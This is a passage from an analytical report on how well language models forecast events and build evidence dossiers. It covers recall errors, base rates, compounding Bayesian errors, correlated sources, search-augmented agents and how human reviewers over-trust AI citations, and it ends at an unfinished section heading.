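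A model without a list of past cases may rely on the ones it remembers. Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, 2026) tested whether poor memory of past events goes with poor forecasts of similar ones. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Of these, 1,300 had closed in 2023 or 2024, and 1,350 were due to close between September 2026 and the end of 2029.

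For each past question, the model had to give the outcome if it genuinely remembered the event, along with supporting details. A wrong outcome scored 0. A correct outcome scored 0.5 if the details contained clear factual errors and 1 if they did not. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the details by searching the web, under instructions to ignore small mistakes such as a date that was a few days off. If the model answered that it did not remember the event, that answer went into a separate category.

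Bhaskara and colleagues then found the ten past questions most similar in wording to each target question. They compared the model's squared error on the target with the shares of those ten that it had remembered wrongly, partly correctly, correctly or not at all. Relative to partly correct recall, the coefficient was 0.20 for wrong recall and 0.07 for no recall. Each additional question remembered wrongly instead of partly correctly was therefore associated with a squared error about 0.02 higher on average, and each additional forgotten question with one about 0.007 higher. The average squared error in the study was between 0.07 and 0.10, so a few false memories were associated with a considerably worse forecast.

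Recall errors matter most for rare events, where one false entry can change the whole count. If a model lists an attack that never happened, a count of zero in 20 years becomes one. An answer that the model has no information is more useful, because it gives the analyst a reason to look for a record.

The study is observational, so it does not show that false memories cause bad forecasts. A model may be poor at both recalling and forecasting a subject because it has seen little reliable text about it. The open questions had no outcomes yet, so Bhaskara and colleagues measured how far each forecast was from the market price, which means a model that was right to disagree with the market would count as wrong.

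The paper scored the closed questions against real outcomes, but those events happened before the models' training ended, so a "forecast" of one could itself be a memory. In that case, the result would mean only that models that misremember one event tend to misremember similar ones. The paper doesn't make clear which set of questions produced the coefficients of 0.20 and 0.07. On the open questions, better recall was associated with forecasts closer to the market price, but this link was no longer statistically significant under a logarithmic measure of error.

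### Asking the model for a base rate

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to start from a base rate. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested this approach among 37 changes to a plain request for a probability. Four models from 2024 answered 100 questions under each version. In one prompt, the researchers asked for "the historical frequency of similar events" and told the model to adjust from there. In another, they asked, "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?"

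The table gives the change in Brier score for the most relevant prompts, with negative numbers being improvements. The models' average scores were around 0.21.

| Prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Frequency in 100 similar cases | −0.014 |
| Base rate first | −0.011 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 |
| Warning against round numbers | +0.011 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

Only the harm from the Bayesian prompt was statistically significant in the main preregistered analysis. A simpler analysis, which did not account for differences in question difficulty, also found significant gains from the first two prompts. A second experiment combined the successful prompts and added two reasoning models, but no combination produced a reliable gain.

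All six models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. The advice to start from a base rate is still in use. For example, the forecasting prompt in *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) tells models to establish the base rate before considering the specifics, and adds "Do not invent specifics you do not have."

One likely reason for the small gains is that these prompts supply no data. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked for a historical frequency, the model had only the question and its own memory, so it could comply by producing a number. Asking for a base rate therefore shows the estimate the model starts from, which may still be wrong.

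Current models use a base rate well when someone supplies it. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave six model set-ups, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a base rate and the accuracy of a test, and asked for the probability after a positive result. Their answers were so close to correct that Jhang dropped the planned tests for base-rate errors. But suppose a test catches 90% of true cases and has a false-alarm rate of 10%. If the true base rate is 1%, a positive result moves the odds from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of 8.3%. A model that uses a base rate of 10% will answer 50%, even if its arithmetic is perfect.

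Jhang also tested a popular way to reduce bias, asking for several estimates and averaging them. Four models, most of them smaller, worked on similar problems, and the table gives their average distance from the correct probability.

| What the prompt asked for | Error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 |
| One number after step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 |
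| Several estimates, each with a weight | 10.51 |

Asking for several estimates made the answers worse, and asking for weights made them worse still. Ignoring the weights in the same responses changed the error by only 0.05 points, so the weighted averaging itself did not cause the decline. Averaging guesses from a single response is also quite different from averaging independent forecasts, because the model can see its earlier guesses when it writes each new one.

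Step-by-step arithmetic helped in Jhang's problems, but the Bayesian prompt made forecasts worse in the study by Schoenegger and colleagues. The models differed, and so did the information they were given. Jhang's problems contained every number the calculation needed, while the forecasting questions left the model to make up the base rate and the likelihood ratios. If those inputs are wrong, the forecast can be wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

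### No events in twenty years

Sometimes an honest count finds nothing. Suppose the agent searches a reliable record and finds no cyberattack in the past 20 years that interrupted the drinking water of 100,000 Americans. Dividing 0 by 20 gives a base rate of zero, which is clearly too low, since an event can be possible without having happened yet. Statisticians have several ways to handle this, and with k events in n years the two simplest are:

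Laplace's rule: (k + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/22 = 4.5% a year

Jeffreys prior: (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) = 0.5/21 = 2.4% a year

Laplace's rule treats every yearly rate between 0% and 100% as equally plausible before any data are considered. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, which suits rare events better. Neither uses any knowledge of water systems, so each would give the same answer for any other event that had not happened in 20 years.

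A third calculation gives the highest rate that is still reasonably plausible given the record. If the yearly rate is r, the chance of 20 years without an event is (1 − r)²⁰. This chance falls to 5% when r is about 14%, which is the 95% upper bound. Twenty years without an event are therefore weak evidence of safety, since they would occur 12% of the time even if the true rate were 10% a year.

The choice of reference class can matter more than the choice of formula. The counts in this table are invented for illustration.

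| Reference class | Events | Laplace | Jeffreys | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, past 20 years | 0 in 20 years | 4.5% | 2.4% | 13.9% |
| US, past 5 years only | 0 in 5 years | 14.3% | 8.3% | 45.1% |
| Ten similar countries, 20 years | 0 in 200 country-years | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| US, attacks that interrupted water for anyone | 4 in 20 years | 22.7% | 21.4% | 40.1% |

An analyst could defend any of these classes. The past five years may represent today's attackers better, but the formulas give a high rate for that period only because it contains so little data. Using ten countries adds data, but that data is relevant only if their utilities face similar threats. The last class includes smaller attacks, so the analyst still has to estimate what share of them would reach 100,000 people. If the dossier gives only a percentage, the analyst cannot see any of these choices.

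The two formulas differ by almost a factor of two when there are no events, but they hardly differ when there are four events. All these calculations assume that the record is complete. "The agent found no attacks" is a much weaker statement than "there were no attacks", especially if utilities have reasons not to disclose them.

### When a correct base rate still misleads

A base rate describes the past, so it misleads when the risk is changing quickly. If attacks on utilities numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in five successive years, the average of 6.2 a year is a poor forecast for the next year, even though it is correct. If the doubling continued, there would be 32 attacks. But such growth often ends abruptly, for example when utilities take their control systems off the internet, and then 32 would be far too high.

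In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that more capable models were worse at forecasting data that grew faster than a straight line and could suddenly change course. They tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, asking each for five percentiles of the outcome, from the 10th to the 90th. They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, which works like a Brier score added up over every possible threshold, so it penalizes a forecast that is far too high more than one that is slightly too high.

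In one experiment, the models received the rising phase of 50 simulated epidemics as plain numbers and forecast up to 210 steps ahead, past the point where a public health measure cut transmission. The table gives the rank correlation between a model's general capability and the quality of its forecasts. A negative number means more capable models forecast worse.

| Data | Correlation |
|---|---|
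| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a similar crash | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices from 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | −0.59 |
| US measles 1928–1962, 2 weeks ahead | +0.64 |
| US measles 1928–1962, 16 weeks ahead | −0.42 |

More capable models did better when growth followed a straight line, so crashes alone did not cause the problem. On accelerating data, they identified the trend more accurately and extended it further. Their upper estimates rose with the trend while their lower estimates stayed much the same, and the upper estimates were far too high when growth stopped.

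Naming the subject helped only sometimes. When Merrill and colleagues told the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases, the correlation changed from −0.49 to +0.39. For hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference, even though the models correctly identified the crisis 46 of the 48 times they were asked directly. In a forecast for Brazil in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was roughly seven million times the actual figure. A dossier can therefore mention the right precedent even if the model doesn't use it in the forecast.

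Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the trend had broken in each, so these results do not show how often models fail this way in practice. The measles data is better evidence of how often they do, because it covers every usable season, including the mild ones. The effect did not appear in the data for influenza, which surges less sharply. The models worked only from series of numbers, mostly with little reasoning, and newer models may behave differently. However, in a separate test on a simulated strategy game, the effect was stronger among models that did reason.

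The strategy game also shows why ordinary forecasting benchmarks can miss the problem. More capable models had better Brier scores on yes-or-no questions about the game (+0.45), but did worse at forecasting the underlying quantities over the longest horizon (−0.42). An insurer who needs to know both whether an attack will happen and how many people would lose their water can't assume that a model with a good Brier score will get the number of people right.

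## How dossier errors move the final estimate

A dossier can contain several errors at once, and Bayes' rule multiplies their effects. In the following invented example, an analyst wants the probability that a certain bill will become law before the current Congress ends. The correct prior is 3%, and no genuine evidence justifies changing it. The analyst's request mentions that they expect the bill to pass, and the dossier comes back with four errors:

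- It gives a base rate of 15%, with no count behind it.
- It reports that the House has passed the bill, which is in fact still in committee. The analyst gives this a likelihood ratio of 6.
- It cites a page for a Senate leader's promise to hold a vote, but the page contains no such promise. The analyst gives this a ratio of 2.
- It selects commentary that favours the bill because the analyst expected it to pass. The analyst gives this a ratio of 1.5.

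All three ratios should have been 1. The table shows the effect of each error alone and of all four together. The last column is the expected Brier score if the true chance is 3%.

| Error | Odds multiplied by | Estimate | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3% | 0.029 |
| Base rate of 15% | 5.7 | 15% | 0.044 |
| False report of passage | 6 | 16% | 0.045 |
| Misattributed promise | 2 | 6% | 0.030 |
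| Lean toward the requester | 1.5 | 4% | 0.029 |
| All four | 103 | 76% | 0.563 |

No single error raises the estimate above 16%, but all four together make an unlikely law look probable. If each error occurred in a separate forecast, the four would add 0.03 to the expected Brier score in total. When they all occur in one forecast, they add 0.53, about 17 times as much.

A small error also moves the estimate more when the dossier already contains others. The lean toward the requester adds about one percentage point to the estimate from an otherwise correct dossier, but eight points when the other three errors are present. An analyst who corrects only the worst error, the false report of passage, still gets 35%, more than ten times the true chance.

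The 76% estimate depends on the errors being independent, meaning that each ratio would be the same whatever else the dossier contained. Suppose the model took its 15% base rate from bills that had already passed one chamber. That rate would already include the effect of passage, so the report of passage should have a ratio of 1, and the estimate would be 35%. Errors can also partly cancel each other out. With a base rate of 0.5% instead of 15%, the other three errors would produce an estimate of 8%.

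### Two claims from one source

Suppose the promise is real evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, but the dossier cites two articles that both took it from the same newsletter. Counting the newsletter once raises the estimate from 3% to 6%, while counting both articles raises it to 11%. If the dossier also contains the original four errors, counting the second article raises the estimate from 76% to 86%.

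Sources often overlap without being copies, as when two reporters interview the same Senate aide. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) cites a standard formula for this overlap, in which k sources are worth k/[1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones if their errors are normally distributed with equal variance and a correlation of ρ. The paper also gives exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time, so that each has a likelihood ratio of 65/35, or 1.86. The table applies these values to the bill when three reports from one source all favour passage.

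| Correlation between reports | Worth in independent reports | 3% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 16.5% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 8.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 6.4% |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 5.4% |

They then gave four models 2,976 artificial problems of this kind, with the correlation stated in the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost exactly right. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three copies as 2.9 separate reports, while GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to the prior.

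Telling a model to count each source only once made Haiku's answers more accurate when the reports were copies, but less accurate when they were independent. It also made Opus and Sol less accurate on independent reports, because they followed the instruction and discarded real evidence.

A real dossier rarely states how its sources are related. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule can make up for this missing information if it uses only the reports and their reliability. In the bill example, the estimate should be 6% if the two agreeing articles share a source and 11% if they don't. The articles could read the same in both cases, so the analyst has to find out where the information in each one came from.

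Models can also treat sources as independent even when they are able to recognize that the sources share an origin. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, gave GPT-5.5 a report of a clinical trial and two other papers, one from the same trial and one from a different trial. When asked which paper was independent, the model chose correctly in all ten attempts for each of three medical claims. But when asked to weigh the evidence for each claim, it marked the second paper from the same trial as independent corroboration in all five attempts per claim. For two later claims, an instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four in five to none.

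The repeated attempts used identical text, so they show that the error was consistent on a few claims but don't show how common it is. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that most models strongly discount exact repetitions, so documents that look different but share an origin are probably the greater danger in a dossier.

### Forecasts with and without a search tool

Gathering evidence usually improves a model's forecasts despite these errors. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tests this with FABench, a set of 287 yes-or-no questions in nine domains. The questions are posed as of 1 July 2026, and all had resolved by mid-September. Agents could search an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before 1 July, plus live web pages that another model had screened for information from after that date.

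Wang and colleagues report accuracy as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). The table shows their results converted back to Brier scores, along with the average number of pages each agent opened per question.

| Model | Without search | With search | Pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 | 3.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 | 0.8 |
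| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 | 6.6 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.247 | 0.233 | 0.6 |

Search improved all eight models, and those that opened more pages tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.83). On 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract, the leading agents were about as accurate as the market price, but without search every model was less accurate. Even so, the scores could be much better. About 62% of the questions resolved Yes, so always answering 62% would have scored 0.236.

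Search improved accuracy on average, but every model became less accurate in at least one domain. On the 15 geopolitical questions, the eight models did slightly worse on average with search. Wang and colleagues suggest that coverage of geopolitics consists largely of commentary and competing predictions. In an earlier set of 232 questions posed as of 1 March, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did worse with either the archive or the web than without search, though agents could make only 20 tool calls per question instead of 100.

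*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested ten models on 150 questions from Kalshi, a regulated prediction market, at five points in each question's life. Web search improved every model's forecasts overall, but made them worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point.

### Where the search misled the models

To find failures that FABench's averages obscure, Wang and colleagues averaged each question's Brier score over the eight models and checked whether the result was worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50%. The table shows how many questions fell on each side of 0.25.

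| | Better than 0.25 with search | Worse than 0.25 with search |
|---|---|---|
| **Better than 0.25 without search** | 159 | 11 |
| **Worse than 0.25 without search** | 41 | 76 |

Search corrected the models' forecasts on 41 of the 117 questions they had been getting wrong and made them worse on 11 of the other 170. These counts ignore the size of the change, so a question whose score moved from 0.24 to 0.26 counts as worse. On 28 of the 76 questions that search did not correct, no model scored better than a forecast of 50% would have.

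Wang and colleagues examined the agents' research on eight questions from an earlier run and describe four of them. In one, the research brought the models' estimates closer to the outcome, which was that the Bank of Korea raised its interest rate in July. Without search, the models gave a 60–83% chance that the bank would hold the rate, because it had done so many times before. After the agents found a split committee vote, guidance from the governor and accelerating inflation, every model lowered its estimate to 30% or less.

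A second question was whether India's space agency would launch its uncrewed Gaganyaan G1 mission by 15 September. No model gave the launch more than a 40% chance when using only the news archive, but four gave it between 50% and 75% when using only web search. The agency did not launch by the deadline. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 had found a social media post relaying a time window for a ground station. They gave the post more weight than a newer statement by the head of the programme, who expected the launch at the end of 2026 or later. The post was more specific than the official statement but came from a less reliable source.

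In the third case, the agents accurately reported a consensus that was wrong. The question was whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. Industry forecasts were well above that figure, and the models gave probabilities of 72–99% with or without search. Some agents found more pessimistic forecasts but treated them as remote possibilities. The film took $43.1 million, less than any published forecast. Checking the citations would not have helped, because the sources did predict a bigger opening.

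The fourth question was whether the U.S. Mint would release a coin with Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September. Agents found that one gold coin would take several months to produce and applied that timeline to every Trump coin. Search lowered every model's estimate, to 35% or less when they had both the archive and the web. The Mint then released a $1 coin on an unannounced fast track. The error resembles using a base rate from the wrong reference class, because the timeline was correct for the gold coin but did not apply to the $1 coin.

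Having both the archive and the web helped most models on the Gaganyaan question, where only the two Qwen models stayed above 30%. But agents with both sources did not generally pick out the better one. Wang and colleagues compared 1,308 forecasts made with both sources against the same model's forecasts from each source alone. The forecast made with both was the best of the three 32% of the time, in the middle 36% and the worst 32%, close to what chance would produce.

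### Rumours, recent headlines and the wrong MATS

An earlier experiment in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* gave models up to ten news snippets per question, without letting them search for more. Karkar and Chopra tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 150 questions, 25 in each of six categories. With the snippets, all four models' Brier scores improved on sports and worsened on entertainment. DeepSeek-R1's correct answers on entertainment fell from 17 of 25 to 10. The categories are too small for the exact changes to be reliable, and newer models may handle snippets better.

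Karkar and Chopra describe three ways in which the snippets misled a model:

- **Recency bias:** the model gave too much weight to the latest news. Its estimate that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025 rose from 34% to 54% after it read about the index returning to 6,000 and strategists raising their targets. The index was not above 6,050 that day.
- **Rumour overweighting:** the model treated speculation as a sign of settled policy. Its estimate that tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June rose from 12% to 42%, but they did not. The paper's main text describes this as a switch from No to Yes, but in the full response in its appendix the answer stays No.
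- **Definition drift:** the model changed its mind about what the question meant. It first took "MATS" to be an academic programme and gave a 58% chance that applications would open in March. The snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the estimate fell to 35%. Applications for the programme did open in March.

These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of about 2.3 for the index, 5.3 for the tariffs and 0.4 for MATS, so the ratios in the invented bill example are about as large as those from some errors in real forecasts. But Karkar and Chopra chose these cases to illustrate failures, so typical errors may be smaller.

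### Why averaging models leaves shared errors in place

An analyst might ask several models for a probability and average the answers. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give an exact formula for how much this can help on a single question:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the forecasts − average squared distance of the forecasts from their average

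Averaging therefore reduces error only to the extent that the forecasts disagree. For *Moana*, the lowest and highest estimates were 72% and 99%. Their average, 85.5%, has a squared error of 0.73, only 0.02 less than the average of the two forecasts' squared errors, 0.75. If five models read the faulty dossier on the bill and all answer 76%, averaging doesn't reduce the error.

Models from different companies often make similar mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. All three gave Yes too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so no weighted average of their forecasts could have removed that bias.

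*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) notes that positively correlated forecasts carry less information than the same number of independent ones. If the formula for overlapping sources applies here, three forecasts correlated at 0.77 carry about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

However, Spiro's correlation overstates how alike the models are. He defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so a forecaster who always answers 30% and another who always answers 70% would have perfectly correlated errors. The models are also old and could not search.

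Newer models still differ in how much they improve an averaged forecast. Aitchison and colleagues tried every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination had two forecasts from a model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok 4 was third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts differed more from the other models' forecasts. Aitchison and colleagues give no confidence intervals and treat the ranking as more reliable than the exact figures.

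A forecast from a different model is therefore a better second opinion than another from the same model, but the different model needs its own evidence too. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that agents that share a search collection or an earlier tool may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. It also finds that a model is more likely to adopt a source's mistake if that wrong answer was already plausible to the model. Several models could thus accept the same false claim even when each is allowed to reject it.

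### Which errors have a measured cost

The best evidence on costly errors comes from company mergers. Jajal, Mucha and colleagues (2026), in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that estimates whether announced deals will close, and tested it on 404 large deals. GPT-5 then classified the causes of the 100 worst forecast errors:

| Cause | Errors |
|---|---|
| Missing, outdated or incorrect background information | 60 |
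| A relevant fact given too little weight | 20 |
| Poorly calibrated probability | 17 |
| Outside shock | 3 |
| Invented information | 0 |

Most of the worst forecasts therefore began with poor evidence rather than a mistake in weighing it. The count of zero for invented information may not hold for dossiers from the open web, because this system searched only curated documents. A language model also assigned the causes after the outcomes were known, when it is easy to pick out a fact that should have counted for more.

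*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) splits each forecast into a base probability and adjustments for particular factors. The adjustments were mostly sound, but the GPT-5.4 agent gave some factors too much weight and missed others, especially those that required combining several sources.

Researchers have measured how often other errors occur, but not how much they worsen forecasts. Onweller and colleagues measured how often citations fail a fact check, but a misattributed claim may concern a detail that does not affect the estimate. In the experiments on sycophancy, researchers did not score forecasts made from complete dossiers. Shao and colleagues found that double counting distorts probabilities in artificial problems, but its effect on real forecasts is unknown. Recall errors are associated with worse forecasts, but may not cause them.

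The evidence doesn't show how often language models misread a bill's status, so the argument for checking it depends on calculating how much such an error changes the estimate. In the bill example, the false report of passage alone raised the estimate from 3% to 16%. An analyst can check a bill's stage in the official record within minutes.

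## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The usual safeguard against a faulty dossier is human review, but automation bias can make reviewers too trusting. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two errors this bias causes. In a commission error, the reviewer acts on wrong output, such as a false report that the House has passed a bill. An analyst will catch that mistake only if they think to check the bill's stage. In an omission error, the reviewer misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. A dossier that lists successful attacks on water utilities but leaves out failed attempts can lead to an omission error, because it contains no false statement for the reviewer to notice.

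In the extreme case, rubber-stamping, the reviewer approves whatever the model produced. This can happen for three reasons:

- The reviewer does not look. The link behind the claim about the House vote stays unopened.
- The reviewer looks but cannot tell. The link opens a long document on the right subject, and the reviewer can't judge whether it supports the figure.
- The reviewer sees the problem and defers. They remember that the bill was in committee last week, but assume the model has found something newer.

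A reminder to open links helps only with the first of these, so it matters which one is most common.

### What aviation and medicine had already shown

Research on automation bias in cockpits and hospitals began long before chatbots. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed it in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found the bias in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. People monitored a machine least well when other tasks competed for their attention, as happens to most analysts with a deadline. A systematic review of clinical decision support by Goddard and colleagues, as summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), found that wrong advice led clinicians to make commission errors, meaning they followed it. These errors depended partly on how the system presented its advice and how much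 effort users put into verifying it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides one of the clearest measurements. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

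| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were simulated, and their 30% error rate is high for a medical product but not for a dossier, since 23% to 61% of the frontier models' citations failed the fact check by Onweller and colleagues. Dossiers can also produce something like the study's run of ten correct suggestions: an analyst who opens the first few links and finds them sound may stop looking just before the bad ones.

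Other evidence suggests that professionals do better than laboratory results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work. Five of the nine used online marketplace workers, who had no stake in the task and earn more by finishing quickly. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in studies where experts showed it on realistic tasks. Dratsch's radiologists were also experts on a realistic task, so the pattern has at least one large exception. An analyst reviewing a dossier in their own field will probably catch more errors than a typical experimental participant, but how many more is unknown.

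### How often people open the sources

People who see a cited answer rarely open the citation. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) followed the browsing of 900 American adults during March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, the machine-written summary at the top of the results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. The 1% figure covers at most three cited links per summary. Many searches are also for things people wouldn't bother to verify, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an analyst would open citations.

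A much smaller study gave people a task closer to a review. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. For every chatbot, the students hovered over less than a quarter of the references and clicked on even fewer. The highest click rate was about 12%, for ChatGPT. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers, even those from chatbots with less accurate references.

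In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. They checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. The study counted a citation as checked if the participant moved the mouse over it, which displayed the web address, so the share of answers for which anyone read a source can be no higher. About 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one.

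Most professional reviewers also fail to check references thoroughly. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers and received 94 usable responses. Among respondents who review papers for journals or conferences, 76.7% do not check references thoroughly. Most respondents said they verify citations in their own work, yet 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them. The true level of checking may therefore be lower than the survey suggests.

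Some of this neglect is reasonable, because checking citations is slow. *GhostCite* checked 2,530 suspicious citations by hand, which took 16 people about a month. A reviewer with an afternoon has to leave most links unopened. Suppose a dossier has 40 citations, 12 of them faulty, and the reviewer opens four at random. If they recognize every fault they see, they have a 78% chance of finding at least one, which should be enough to make them distrust the dossier. But they have only a 10% chance of opening the one citation that changed the estimate.

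### Why a bad citation still reassures

Citations can affect readers who don't open them. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) describes a randomized experiment with 4,927 participants representative of American adults. All of them saw answers to questions on public issues, such as whether more gun control leads to less crime. Adding reference links to an AI answer raised people's trust in it and their willingness to share it. The increase was just as large when the links were broken, invalid or invented.

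Participants who saw AI answers with links clicked more and spent longer on the answers than those who saw AI answers without links. But people who trusted the AI more spent less time evaluating its answers, so readers reassured by the links may check less carefully.

Ding and colleagues found that one citation raised trust as much as five did, which means that readers give little weight to how much support a claim has. People trusted answers less when the citations were random, taken from other participants' questions, than when they were relevant. When people checked a random citation, they rated the answer 7.55 out of 10 on average, about the same as an answer with no citation (7.73).

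The two experiments may have had different results because one fault was more obvious than the other. An address taken from somebody else's question often looks out of place and can be spotted at a glance, while an invented link can look exactly right. The usual fault in a dossier, an on-topic page that doesn't contain the claim, should be harder to notice than either.

### Recognizing a wrong answer

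A reviewer who does engage with the content may still accept a confident mistake. In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave reasoning puzzles to 1,372 people in three experiments. Each puzzle has an intuitive answer that is wrong and a right answer that takes a little thought. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. According to Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without AI when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports accuracy of about 31% with the faulty chatbot, so people working alone must have scored about 46%. The faulty chatbot therefore reduced the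 number of correct answers by roughly a third.

Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of these experiments, with 359 people, participants followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. If reviewers approved supported and unsupported claims in a dossier at those rates, the likelihood ratio for an approval would be 92.7/79.8, or 1.16. If 77% of the claims were supported, an approved claim would then have an 80% chance of being supported, which is barely better than learning that its link works.

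In the bill example, four errors together raised a 3% chance to 76%. If a reviewer catches each error at the same 20.2% rate, independently of the others, the reviewer misses all four in 41% of reviews and catches all four in fewer than one in 500. That rate comes from puzzles rather than dossiers, and a legislative specialist would surely do better on the false report of a House vote, but a reviewer would need a much higher rate to catch all four errors reliably.

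Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied how people decide whether to answer at all. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants each got six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that language models tend to get wrong, so following the AI's advice was almost always a mistake.

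In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could ask a chatbot. When the experiment was repeated with wrong answers written in advance, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the next experiment, access to the chatbot cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it.

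This matters especially for base rates. "Nobody has counted this" is often the correct entry in a dossier, and a reviewer starting from a blank page might well write it, but they are probably less likely to if "2% a year" is already there. The experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect, because the advice was nearly always wrong and participants had little reason to suspect it. People have good reason to follow a model that is usually right.

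Many participants in these experiments would have answered correctly without the chatbot, so ignorance can't fully explain their mistakes. They may have accepted the advice without working out the answer, or worked it out and then abandoned it. None of the experiments recorded people's answers before and after the advice in a way that would distinguish the two. Of the three reasons for rubber-stamping, deferring despite having seen the problem has the least direct evidence.

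### An experiment with real forecasts

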